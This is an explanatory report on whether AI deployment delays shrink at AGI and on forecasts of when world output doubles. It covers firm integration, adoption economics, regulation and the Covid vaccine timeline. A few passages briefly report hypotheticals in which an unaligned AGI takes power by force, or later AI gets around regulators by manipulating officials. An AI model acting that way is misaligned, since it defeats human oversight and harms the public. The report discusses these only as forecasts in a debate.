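# Deployment delays before and after AGI, and forecasts of when the world economy doubles

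## The forecast of economic doubling and what counts as a deployment delay

Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In recent decades it has grown by roughly 3% a year. Some researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that systems able to do most human work would raise that rate tenfold or more. They disagree about whether world output would first grow unusually fast for several years or go straight from roughly its present pace to doubling within a year.

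Part of the disagreement is about the deployment delay, the time between when a system can do a kind of work and when it does that work widely in the economy. If limited systems take many years to spread and far more capable ones take only one year, the effects of both could arrive almost together, and there might be no years of intermediate growth.

### Growth rates and doubling times

At a steady yearly growth rate $g$, written as a fraction, output doubles in

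$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

| Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 5% | about 14 years |
| 9% | about 8 years |
| 19% | about 4 years |
| 41% | about 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

Growth rarely stays constant, but the economy doubles whenever the yearly growth factors multiply to two. For example, growth of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years doubles it in four years, since 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 is about 2.01.

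Doubling times have shortened over the long run, mostly in modest steps. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson calculates them from a data set by David Roodman. Output would have doubled in 223 years at the average growth rate of 1500 to 1820, in 33 years at that of 1870 to 1913, and in 19 years at that of 2000 to 2019. Davidson then divides each doubling time by the one after it. The ratios ranged from two to just under three between 1100 and 1913, and have all been below two since. In a hypothetical future he describes, doubling times fall from 24 years to eight, then two, then one, which gives ratios of three, four and two. He counts a transition as fast if the ratio is four or more and slow if it is two or less.

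### The doubling test

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. These categories leave open which events mark a takeoff's start and end.

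Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), proposed a criterion that is easier to check in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Under this criterion, which this report calls the doubling test, takeoff is slow if a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative here, because doubling in four years requires output to grow by an average of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate.

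Christiano reasoned that before there is AI powerful enough to double output in a year, there will be less powerful AI that might well bring about growth of 50%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be a matter of years. The 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the general principle that whoever can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier.

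The argument also requires people to deploy the less powerful AI in time. Even if merely very powerful AI exists for several years and would be nearly as useful as its successor, too little of the economy might be using it by the time the successor arrives.

Christiano's criterion requires a "complete" four-year doubling, meaning that the slower doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise, almost any one-year doubling would also complete a four-year doubling, and the test would exclude almost nothing. For example, if output grows by 4%, 6% and 10% in three successive years and then by 100% in the fourth, it multiplies by about 2.4 over the four years, but nearly all of that growth comes from the last year. Growth of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years passes the test, provided the year of 100% growth comes afterwards.

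Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied this reading to the whole record of world output. He found two cases in which output doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, with no earlier doubling that took 4,000 years or less, and between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently with none that took 24,000 years or less. The records for the older case are sparse, and it coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Historically, then, such a slower doubling has normally come first, but the exceptions fall around one of the few economic transitions that anyone compares with advanced AI.

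Gradual progress in AI does not guarantee that the economy will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part can grow smoothly for years while it is too small to matter, then quickly come to dominate the total. Christiano replied with a simple calculation. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output has roughly caught up with human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to about half the total. That nearly doubles the economy, and ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest.

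The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI output triples each year. If AI output grows tenfold each year while human output grows at 3%, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has then risen by only about 26% over the preceding four years, so the test fails by a wide margin. Christiano expected several complications to slow the real process, including that people and AI often produce more together than they would separately. In this arithmetic, "AI output" means work that AI is actually doing, so its growth depends on how fast people adopt the systems as well as how fast the systems improve.

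### What AI can do and what it does

Davidson's report and his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), define more precise terms than "very powerful" and "incredibly powerful". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can readily do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together. Superintelligence greatly surpasses humans at essentially all of those tasks. A pre-AGI system can do some economically valuable cognitive tasks but not nearly all of them.

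Cognitive tasks include parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not physical work like turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, so AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks can do the tasks that accounted for 20% of those earnings.

He then distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities improve around the level of AGI. His main measure of it is the number of years from when AI could readily automate a fifth of these tasks, by that weighting, to when it could automate all of them. The abstract published by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he wrote the report for, also leads with this measure. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's actual effect on the economy grows over the same period. One of his measures of it is the time that growth in world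 output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. The doubling test is a measure of impact takeoff, since it refers only to output.

The word "readily" builds some of the deployment delay into Davidson's measure of capability. By his definition, AI can readily do a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and organisations could complete them within a year if they made them a priority. Suppose a system could assess a batch of tidy sample insurance claims without error, but would need three years of work on an insurer's records and procedures before it could handle real ones. Davidson would not yet count it as able to readily process claims.

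Two observers can therefore agree about every event and still report different delays, because one starts counting when the software passes its trial on sample claims and the other when only a year of work remains. A later system that can handle disorderly records might meet Davidson's conditions as soon as it exists. Part of the advantage of more advanced AI would then appear as a faster capability takeoff and would not change the delay that follows. His measure of automation also requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task, so a chip shortage can postpone the date when capability counts as having arrived.

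### The parts of a deployment delay

The insurance software passes through two stages on its way into general use. During the release delay, the developer has the system but does not offer it generally. It may be testing the system for faults or limiting it to a few customers. Davidson mentions that a laboratory may also put off selling its best systems because it prefers to use them to build better ones.

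The adoption delay runs from when the software becomes available to when it is widely used. An insurer has to do integration work, which means connecting the software to policy records, deciding which claims a person must still review, rewriting procedures and changing its claims handlers' jobs. It may also wait for a regulator's approval or see no need to hurry, and its competitors may start years later. If the developer holds the software back for six months and most of the industry takes another five and a half years to adopt it, the deployment delay is six years.

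More time can pass before the effect shows in output statistics. An insurer that settles the same number of claims with half the staff has cut its costs, but the world is not yet producing more. Output rises as the former claims handlers find other work, or as cheaper cover attracts more customers, and statistical offices must then collect the figures. Davidson describes economic measures as lagging indicators of AI capability for this kind of reason. He notes that new technologies, such as computers and the internet, typically take decades to noticeably affect growth.

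Deployment delays affect how abrupt growth is only if they change from one system to the next. If every system took six years to spread, the economic effects of AI would follow its capabilities in the same order and at the same intervals, six years late. Davidson says that if delays to broad adoption get shorter for more advanced AI, impact takeoff will be faster than capability takeoff.

Suppose the claims software becomes capable in year 0 and takes six years to spread, while an AGI that can do the same job and most other office work becomes capable in year 4 and takes one year to spread. The AGI is in wide use in year 5, a year before the claims software would have been. In general, the time between two systems' effects equals the time between their capabilities minus the fall in the deployment delay. If the delay falls by more than the time between the capabilities, the later system is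 in wide use first.

The world could still pass the doubling test even if delays fell a lot. If the AGI had come in year 20, the older software would have been in wide use for fourteen years before it. Whether output doubled over four of those years would depend on how much such systems could add to growth when everyone used them. The four-year doubling would fail to occur only if capable pre-AGI systems arrived shortly before AGI, relative to the time they take to spread, and AGI spread much faster than they did.

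Davidson offered the claim as one possibility among several. In the opposite case, AI's capabilities rise quickly, but impact takeoff is slow because regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles take decades to overcome. For AGI aligned with human aims, he weakly expected impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff. In his extreme case of shrinking delays, rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until an unaligned AGI takes power by force, after which its impact no longer depends on people choosing to adopt it.

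### Where the dispute arose

The argument over speed is older than the doubling test. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a widely read blog. Hanson expected the transition to take decades, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between hours and a few years. Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 post. He had already considered the objection that AGI would be much quicker to deploy than earlier AI, and he answered that deployment times would fall gradually, with AI slightly short of AGI taking an intermediate time to spread.

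Yudkowsky disputed this in written exchanges with Christiano in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI might be able to drive cars some years before superintelligence. But he argued that getting governments to allow the cars on the road would take longer than those few years, so their contribution to output would come too late. An intermediate system helps Christiano's case only if its deployment time is short compared with the time left before AGI, and Yudkowsky expected very little time to be left. He also doubted the test for a separate reason, that AI's abilities might themselves jump. Davidson's 2023 report distinguished these two disagreements by forecasting the growth of AI's abilities separately from the growth of its economic effects.

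## Arguments about adoption inside firms: integration work, waiting, and AI that installs itself

The argument for a much shorter delay at AGI starts with the firms that buy AI, because they do most of the integration work. A more capable system might require fewer changes from a firm and make many of them itself. Firms that expect such a system might also put off buying weaker ones, which would lengthen the delay for pre-AGI systems.

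### Part of a job or the whole job

A claims handler at an insurer reads each claim, checks the policy, calls the customer, looks for signs of fraud and approves the payment. Suppose AI can do the reading and the policy check, which take up a fifth of the handler's day. The insurer doesn't save a fifth of a salary, because the time is freed a few minutes at a time between calls, and the handler may spend some of it checking the AI's summaries. To cut costs, the insurer has to reorganise a team of five so that four people can do the work. That changes who speaks to which customer, how files pass between colleagues and who is responsible for mistakes.

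Davidson gives the general reason why firms are slow to automate part of a job in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The tasks in a job depend on one another in messy ways, and firms have arranged the work around one person who knows the full context. Firms do restructure to allow for partial automation, but he says this typically takes decades. If AI goes from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them within a few years, firms will not have time to restructure.

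Davidson uses this as an argument about capability, because by "readily" he excludes systems that firms could not fit into their work within a year. The first AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks with so little restructuring must be fairly advanced, so it may not be much easier to build than AGI. He still expects partial automation to come first, but perhaps only slightly before AGI.

A system that does the whole job could avoid most of the restructuring. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, described a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee, message colleagues, use the same software and work independently on a project for weeks. He compared the models of 2024 to a clever recruit five minutes after arriving, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. To become drop-in workers, they would have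 to absorb that background, work on one problem for weeks instead of minutes, and operate a computer as a person does.

Aschenbrenner thought firms would need to do a lot of tedious work to get value from intermediate AI models, and that this might take longer than developing the drop-in worker. In that case, the drop-in worker would arrive while firms were still integrating the earlier models, and the economic value of AI would jump. He called this a "sonic boom" effect and thought it plausible.

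### The comparison with immigrants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument by comparing AGI to immigrants. Skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants start contributing to an economy almost at once, without anyone rebuilding it for them. They learn the local procedures, ask questions and find something useful to do. Byrnes argues that AGI could do the same, since by definition it can do the cognitive work involved.

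In *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, Jason Crawford notes that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. He guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, which is faster but still slow. A commenter on the post replies that decades is the right expectation for a new technology, but years is right for an educated and enterprising immigrant. Pre-AGI systems resemble a new technology in this respect, but AGI might be more like the immigrant, in which case its deployment delay could be much shorter.

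Immigration is better evidence about one worker joining one firm than about an economy taking on as many new workers as it already has. A new arrival usually joins a team with a manager, colleagues who can answer questions, and customers. An insurer offered ten thousand capable claims handlers would first need enough claims to keep them busy. Byrnes addresses part of this in the comments under his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. He points out that when a population grows through births or immigration, both demand and production rise for nearly every product, and he expects the same of a growing population of AGIs. One commenter objected that people consume things for their own sake and that it was unclear how AI would. Byrnes answered that ambitious people also spend money on projects, such as curing a disease or reaching Mars, and that AGIs could too.

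That answer covers whether there would eventually be enough work for the new workers, but not how quickly firms could find it for them. Immigration has seldom been anywhere near large enough to show how quickly they could.

### Slow adoption or missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Byrnes's comparison to support a stronger claim. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that the limited use of AI, which people blame on slow adoption, is due to models lacking the abilities that most jobs require. If models were really like human workers, he says, companies could take them on more easily than people. An AI could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and pick up skills from other copies. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could run as many copies as they liked of a model that had already done the job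 well. Companies already accept the trouble of hiring people, so he sees little reason for them to refuse something easier.

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem they could easily train a model for. Patel thought this reply missed why people are valuable. The biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and her next small task will be different again. A person can learn each task from a few words of correction, whereas building a training program for each one would not be worthwhile.

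On this view, firms do much of their integration work because current AI cannot learn on the job. An insurer, for example, writes detailed instructions, tidies its records and builds checks because the software cannot pick up the company's habits as a new employee would. A system that could learn them would need far less of this work.

Patel also points to AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2025, he estimated that AGI could earn roughly 10,000 times as much, since knowledge workers' wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with hiring, because slow adoption would keep revenue low too. Competition between developers could also hold the price of AI's work well below the wage for the same work.

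If Patel is right, he also weakens half of the case for an abrupt change, the half that assumes pre-AGI systems will be capable for years before firms use them widely. If firms make little use of today's systems because those systems cannot do the work, their slow spread is not evidence of a long deployment delay. A system that could do a whole job might spread quickly even if it did far too poorly at other jobs to count as AGI. Growth could still be abrupt, but the cause would be a sudden gain in ability.

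### Firms take time even with willing workers

Firms take time to absorb new people. A company that wants an accountant may advertise the post, hold interviews, wait for the new hire to leave another job, and then wait several more months before giving them authority over payments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, raised a version of this objection in February 2026, when Patel put the argument to him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

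Amodei's main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He said a developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt such products many months before a company like a large food seller does. The delay comes from steps inside the large company rather than from failings in the software. Lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, and someone has to arrange access for everyone. Senior managers have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to the managers below them how 3,000 developers will start using it.

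Amodei thought that AGI would face these delays too. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast". He thought that the "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI with abilities beyond most experts', might be one or two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after that, or conceivably five years, though he doubted it would take that long. Fortune (2026) reports that he also cites these delays as his reason for expecting AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years.

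Amodei sells the product, so he has reasons to describe its adoption as rapid. This makes his admission that it takes time more persuasive, as does his saying he acts on it. Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, and he said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and received $800 billion. He therefore buys less than his forecast of AI's abilities would justify.

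Patel accepted that adoption might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei agreed that AGI had not yet arrived, though he thought it much closer than Patel did. Their remaining disagreement about adoption is whether AGI would take months or a few years to spread. Either would be much shorter than the decades Davidson gives for restructuring around partial automation. The difference still matters for the doubling test, because earlier systems can raise output during each extra year that AGI takes to spread.

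Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the deeper objection that the drop-in worker may not be able to arrive first. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their view as saying that each round of progress in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. For example, a system might learn to handle an insurer's disorderly records only by working on them and making mistakes. If so, firms would have to do much of the integration work for pre-AGI systems before anyone could build AGI, and the two would not reach the economy together.

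The usual reply is that developers can improve some abilities, especially programming, mostly in the laboratory. *Lab vs. Life* also mentions the suggestion that an AI with superhuman programming ability might have general skills that let it advance quickly in other areas without much feedback. So the dispute is partly about how well skills transfer between kinds of work. If a system learned office work mainly from simulated offices and then succeeded in real ones, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

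AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. One of its examples of slow adoption is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A hospital's medical director holds long meetings about the tool, the hospital pays millions of dollars for it, and IT experts then integrate it. Those early tools were simple statistical predictors, very different from today's language models.

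Firms that adopt AI aggressively matter most where a few organisations can change the outcome, as when AI developers use AI to improve AI. They matter less for world output, which depends on everyone. If firms that produce a tenth of an economy's output double their production and the rest do not change, the total rises by 10%. To raise it further, the early adopters have to win customers from slower firms, or the slower firms have to copy them. A new insurer could avoid the integration work by building its business around AI from the start, but it would still have to persuade people to change insurer.

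### AI that does the integration work

The arguments so far concern how much a firm has to change, but AI might also make those changes. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, said in a 2021 exchange, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, that AI's economic impact increases "superlinearly", meaning faster than in proportion to its abilities. One reason he gave was that later AI "can better manage its own introduction". Another was that it would depend less on people to do the remaining work, both in production and in bringing AI into use.

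The effect on production follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose AI does a fraction $s$ of a job's work in no time, and people take as long as before over the rest. Each person can then produce

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as much. When AI does half the work, output per person doubles. At 80% it is five times the original, and at 90% it is ten times. The last step of ten percentage points adds more output than the first 80 points did. As $s$ approaches one, people's time stops being the limit and something else takes its place, such as customers, machinery or computing power.

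The same reasoning applies to an integration project. The table below gives invented figures for an insurer whose project takes three years when people do every step in sequence.

| Step | Months with people alone | Months with capable AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up records | 12 | 1 | Permit access to customers' files |
| Connecting software | 8 | 1 | Grant passwords and access rights |
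| Redesigning procedures | 6 | 3 | Decide who answers for errors |
| Training staff | 4 | 2 | Attend, practise and accept the change |
| Legal, security and management approval | 6 | 6 | Everything |
| Total | 36 | 13 | |

AI could do nearly all the work of cleaning records and connecting software, since it can read old files, find duplicates, and write and test the missing connections. Amodei gave the example of an old program that checks software before release and has to be changed before a new tool will work. He said the model can rewrite that program, but someone has to tell it to.

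AI can do only part of the work of redesigning procedures. It can trace how a claim moves through the company and propose a shorter route, but managers have to decide who can refuse a claim. The people who know how the procedures really work may also be the ones whose jobs are at risk. For staff training, Shulman imagined AI that coaches manual workers to raise their skill. That could replace a classroom course, though the workers would still need time to learn.

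In these figures, approval grows from a sixth of the project's length to almost half. Further improving AI at the technical steps would then save little time. Even if those steps took no time, the insurer would wait at least six months for approval, plus whatever time its staff needed.

An insurer also has to trust AI with its records before the AI can start cleaning them. One security review of a broadly capable system might cover work that would otherwise require ten products, each with its own review. But a system with access to everything could also do more damage, so reviewers have reason to take longer.

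Managers can shorten these steps when they want a product badly enough. Amodei said that large enterprises were shortcutting their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, and moving much faster than when Anthropic sold them only a way to connect their own software to its models. Amodei's company sells both products, but if his account is accurate, the delay was already getting shorter from one pre-AGI product to the next.

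Yudkowsky doubted that people would use AI as sensibly as such arguments suppose. In his exchange with Shulman, he said that people already fail to do many useful things with existing technology, such as building cities where fences and gates keep pedestrians away from robotic cars. After OpenAI's language model GPT-2 appeared in 2019, he thought good universal translation might be near, but it had not arrived by 2021. He criticized Shulman's list of profitable uses for including only cheerful possibilities and leaving out disaster. He expected little change in output until shortly before AI ended the world, as he feared it would.

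Shulman replied that past growth already reflects a normal amount of foolishness. New technologies raised output even though people misused or neglected many of them, and he argued that AI would have a larger effect than earlier technologies even if people misused or neglected it to a similar degree. Both men could be right about different years, because a five-year delay caused by foolishness does little harm to a technology with fifty years to spread but removes most of the effect of one that AGI will replace in six.

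Despite his argument, Shulman thought a great deal of economic value was likely to come before AGI, from systems with worse general intelligence but far more experience than any person. These systems can include AI that helps with its own deployment. He thought broadly human-level AGI would then lead to an explosion of further progress in less than a year.

### Waiting for something better

A firm that knows how to use today's AI may still wait because it expects a better system soon. Rapid progress can therefore slow the adoption of existing systems. The decision depends on how much the firm would have to spend now, how soon the better system will arrive, and how much of the spending will remain useful afterwards.

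Suppose integrating AI would cost an insurer $10 million now and save it $3 million a year. If a system that needs no integration work will arrive in two years, the insurer saves $6 million before switching and loses $4 million overall. If that system is ten years away, the insurer saves $30 million and gains $20 million overall. The insurer breaks even if the wait is three years and four months.

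This assumes that the spending is worthless once the better system arrives. Suppose instead that the better system also needs integration work, and that half of the work the insurer does today will carry over. Adopting now then saves the insurer $5 million later. If the better system is two years away, the $4 million loss becomes a $1 million gain.

| Time until the better system | Gain if nothing carries over | Gain if half carries over |
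|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −$7 million | −$2 million |
| 2 years | −$4 million | +$1 million |
| 5 years | +$5 million | +$10 million |
| 10 years | +$20 million | +$25 million |

The table ignores the time that integration takes and the return that the insurer could earn on its money elsewhere. Both encourage waiting. Let $C$ be the cost of integration, $S$ the yearly saving, $T$ the years until the better system arrives, $L$ the years before the savings begin and $k$ the share of the work that carries over. Provided the savings begin before the better system arrives, adopting now pays if

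$$S(T-L) + kC > C.$$

If integration takes a year and a replacement comes after two years, the insurer collects only one year of savings. It then loses $2 million, even if half the integration work carries over to the replacement. The $1 million gain in the table also disappears if the insurer wants a return of more than about 6% a year on its investment and receives each year's savings at year-end.

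Some of the integration work seems likely to carry over. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper by Gregor Schubert, who found that companies that embraced remote work early have adopted AI faster than others and relied less on new remote hires. These companies may have done part of the integration work for AI when they moved meetings, messages and documents online. But firms that like new technology might have adopted both early, so the pattern does not prove that remote work led to faster AI adoption. Even a drop-in remote worker needs the job to take place through a computer, so an insurer that still kept paper files would have to digitize them first.

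Waiting also requires some confidence about when the better system will arrive. Suppose the insurer thinks a system needing no integration will arrive in either two years or ten. It can adopt now, or wait two years and then decide. If the better system has not arrived by then, adopting late still yields eight years of savings and a gain of $14 million. Ignoring the cost of money, waiting is better only if the insurer thinks the early date is more than 60% likely. Many firms will not be that sure, and a rival that adopts now could use its savings to cut prices and take customers from those that wait.

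Waiting will probably also delay some uses of AI more than others. A programming tool that costs little to set up can pay for itself in weeks, so firms have almost no reason to put off buying it. They have far more reason to postpone rebuilding a department around AI, but without that rebuilding, gains on a fifth of everyone's tasks are unlikely to raise output substantially.

Firms can have reason to delay installing AI if they expect AI to make integration cheaper. If the insurer expects AI to reduce its integration cost from $10 million to $4 million within two years, waiting cuts that cost by $6 million but forgoes $6 million in savings from using the system, so the insurer does equally well either way. If it expects a larger reduction, it does better to wait, even if the later system is no more capable than today's.

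### Which effects require AGI

A system that has all the abilities a job uses could take over the complete job without being AGI, so AI might replace customer-support staff years before it could replace lawyers. Integration work would then fall in one occupation after another. But nearly every job involves learning on the job, so if AI suddenly gained that ability, it would become easier to employ almost everywhere. Patel expects developers to achieve this in stages, and when he wrote, he thought human-level learning was perhaps five to ten years away. Computer use, which a drop-in worker also needs, has improved in stages too. Amodei said in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but that reliability still limited deployment.

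AI needs even less generality to do integration work. A good programming system can connect software and clean up records even if it is poor at most other jobs, and firms can use it to install other pre-AGI systems. Sudden changes are more likely in what people allow AI to do. A company might keep AI away from its payments for years and then, after one persuasive trial, let it do nearly everything. A widespread belief that something better is close is enough to make firms wait, even if AI has gained no new ability, and waiting lengthens the delay for systems already on sale.

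Christiano responded to the case for an abrupt change by arguing that the deployment delay would fall gradually. The table compares a gradual fall with a sudden one for four systems that become capable at two-year intervals, the last of which is AGI.

| System | Year it becomes capable | Gradual fall: delay, year of wide use | Sudden fall: delay, year of wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 years, year 5 | 5 years, year 5 |
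| Second | 2 | 4 years, year 6 | 5 years, year 7 |
| Third | 4 | 3 years, year 7 | 5 years, year 9 |
| AGI | 6 | 2 years, year 8 | 2 years, year 8 |

The first system and AGI come into wide use in the same years whether delays fall gradually or suddenly. With a gradual fall, the second system is in wide use for two years before AGI is, and the third for one. With a sudden fall, the second has only one year, and AGI comes into wide use before the third. Christiano's answer therefore helps his case, but even a gradual fall leaves no time between systems if it is too steep. For example, delays of eight, six, four and two years would bring all four into wide use in year 8.

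## Arguments about limits outside the firm: law, politics, caution and physical capital

An insurer that has finished its integration work may still have to wait for permission to let AI settle claims. A builder with a perfect plan for a block of flats still needs planning consent, cranes and cement. A delay that is the same for every AI system does not change the order of their effects, so the question for each limit is whether a more capable system gets past it sooner.

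### Regulation and the sectors it covers

Yudkowsky doubted that governments would allow driverless cars on the road in time. More generally, in 2021 he expected regulators to hold up pre-AGI systems until some later AI could get around them, perhaps by manipulating officials. He considered that ability dangerous to give an AI. Countries could already raise output a great deal by admitting more immigrants and allowing more homes, but they choose not to, so he expected them to stop AI from building homes too. Flawless translation would still leave many barriers to trade and foreign hiring, because language is only one of them.

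If he is right, improvements in AI would not shorten the delay over a wide range of capability, but past some point they would remove it. For example, making software twice as good at designing houses would not speed up planning consent. Output could therefore jump even if AI's abilities rose smoothly.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman doubted that regulation covers enough of the economy for this. He went through US output by industry, looking for places where existing rules already allow automation.

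| Industry | Rough yearly size | Why Shulman thought it open to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | Robotic factories are legal, and companies can build them in friendly places |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could do sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | AI could take orders and track stock, mostly within existing rules |
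| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Hardly any rules cover how people write it |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Few rules apply, and the main limit is the robots' software |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators have been keen to allow cars that are as safe as human drivers |

He added that Tesla dropped plans for more fully robotic factories because the robots were not good enough, not because of any law. Even where the law requires a licensed doctor or lawyer, one licence-holder could pass on a machine's advice to many more clients. He thought large numbers of very persuasive chatbots could more than double US output by working as salespeople and coaching manual workers.

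Yudkowsky answered that Amazon could not ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had plenty of market share to win. But when Amazon wins a customer from another shop, total output rises only by the value of what the freed labour and buildings go on to produce. So Yudkowsky's objection has some force for the economy as a whole, even if Amazon itself could keep growing.

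In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado also went through the economy by sector, but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that AI does not address what holds back the largest sectors. Local politics limits the supply of housing, and the internet had not ended the commissions of almost 6% that American estate agents charge. Building a solar farm, a power line or a mine involves years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In health, he cited a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, which he blamed mostly on the industry's own dysfunction. He was sure that AI would transform the media, where few rules apply, but the media make up only about 2% of world output.

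Shulman and Dourado mostly looked at different industries, so both could be right about the ones they chose. What matters for the doubling test is how much the open industries can grow if the others do not. If a share $u$ of the economy is open to AI and the rest stays the same size, total output doubles when the open part has multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{1}{u}.$$

| Share open to AI | Times its output must multiply | Growth per year needed over four years |
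|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 19% |
| 75% | 2.3 | 24% |
| 50% | 3 | 32% |
| 25% | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | 11 | 82% |

The industries in Shulman's list make up very roughly a quarter of the US economy, which was worth about $22 trillion a year in early 2021. For the whole economy to double in four years with no growth elsewhere, these industries would have to grow by about 50% a year, and buyers would have to want five times as many of their products. As those products became cheaper, statisticians would give them less weight in total output, so the industries would have to grow even faster. But other industries would grow somewhat if doctors and lawyers could use AI under their own licences.

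A comment on the forum post *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* suggests that a single industry could speed up growth on its own. If chip production grew by 30% a year, it would become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040, or by around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. Speeding up growth is a much weaker result than doubling the economy, though. World chip sales were a little over half a percent of world output in 2022, so even if they doubled every year, they would take more than seven years to match the rest of the economy.

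Competition between governments could weaken regulation as AI becomes more valuable. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that if one US state bans robots, factories will move to another state, and if the United States gives up robots and China does not, China will soon have a far larger industrial base. He expects regulation to slow deployment but thinks it would be very hard to stop deployment everywhere. His argument works best for factories, because companies can choose where to put them. Homes and hospitals have to be near the people who use them, so a city that restricts building is under less pressure to lift its restrictions.

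Regulators can also hold a system back for longer because it is more capable. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release, at a time when AI models had become strong at hacking. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against very fast growth and judges most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it counts how strongly governments will respond to AI among the main open questions.

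### Covid vaccines

Yudkowsky used the Covid vaccine as an example of how regulation can still cause delays when technology improves. He said in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that could do it in an hour would be of little use. The dates for Moderna's vaccine support him on this point.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the virus's published genetic sequence | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
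| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| Trials in people | 16 March to 30 November 2020 | 8½ months |
| Review by the US regulator | 30 November to 18 December 2020 | 18 days |

Vaccinating people took longer than all of this. By the end of 2021, a little under 60% of the world's population had received at least one dose of any company's vaccine. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten had.

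Moderna's vaccine took two days to design, and the regulator's review took less than three weeks. Most of the time before approval went on trials, which the law requires but which also produce knowledge that nobody has beforehand. A trial of this kind ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups, and better vaccine design cannot make the placebo group fall ill sooner. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and its final count was 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. AI might shorten trials by finding places where infections are about to rise. It might also eventually predict a vaccine's effects so well that regulators accept smaller trials, but it would first need a record of correct predictions.

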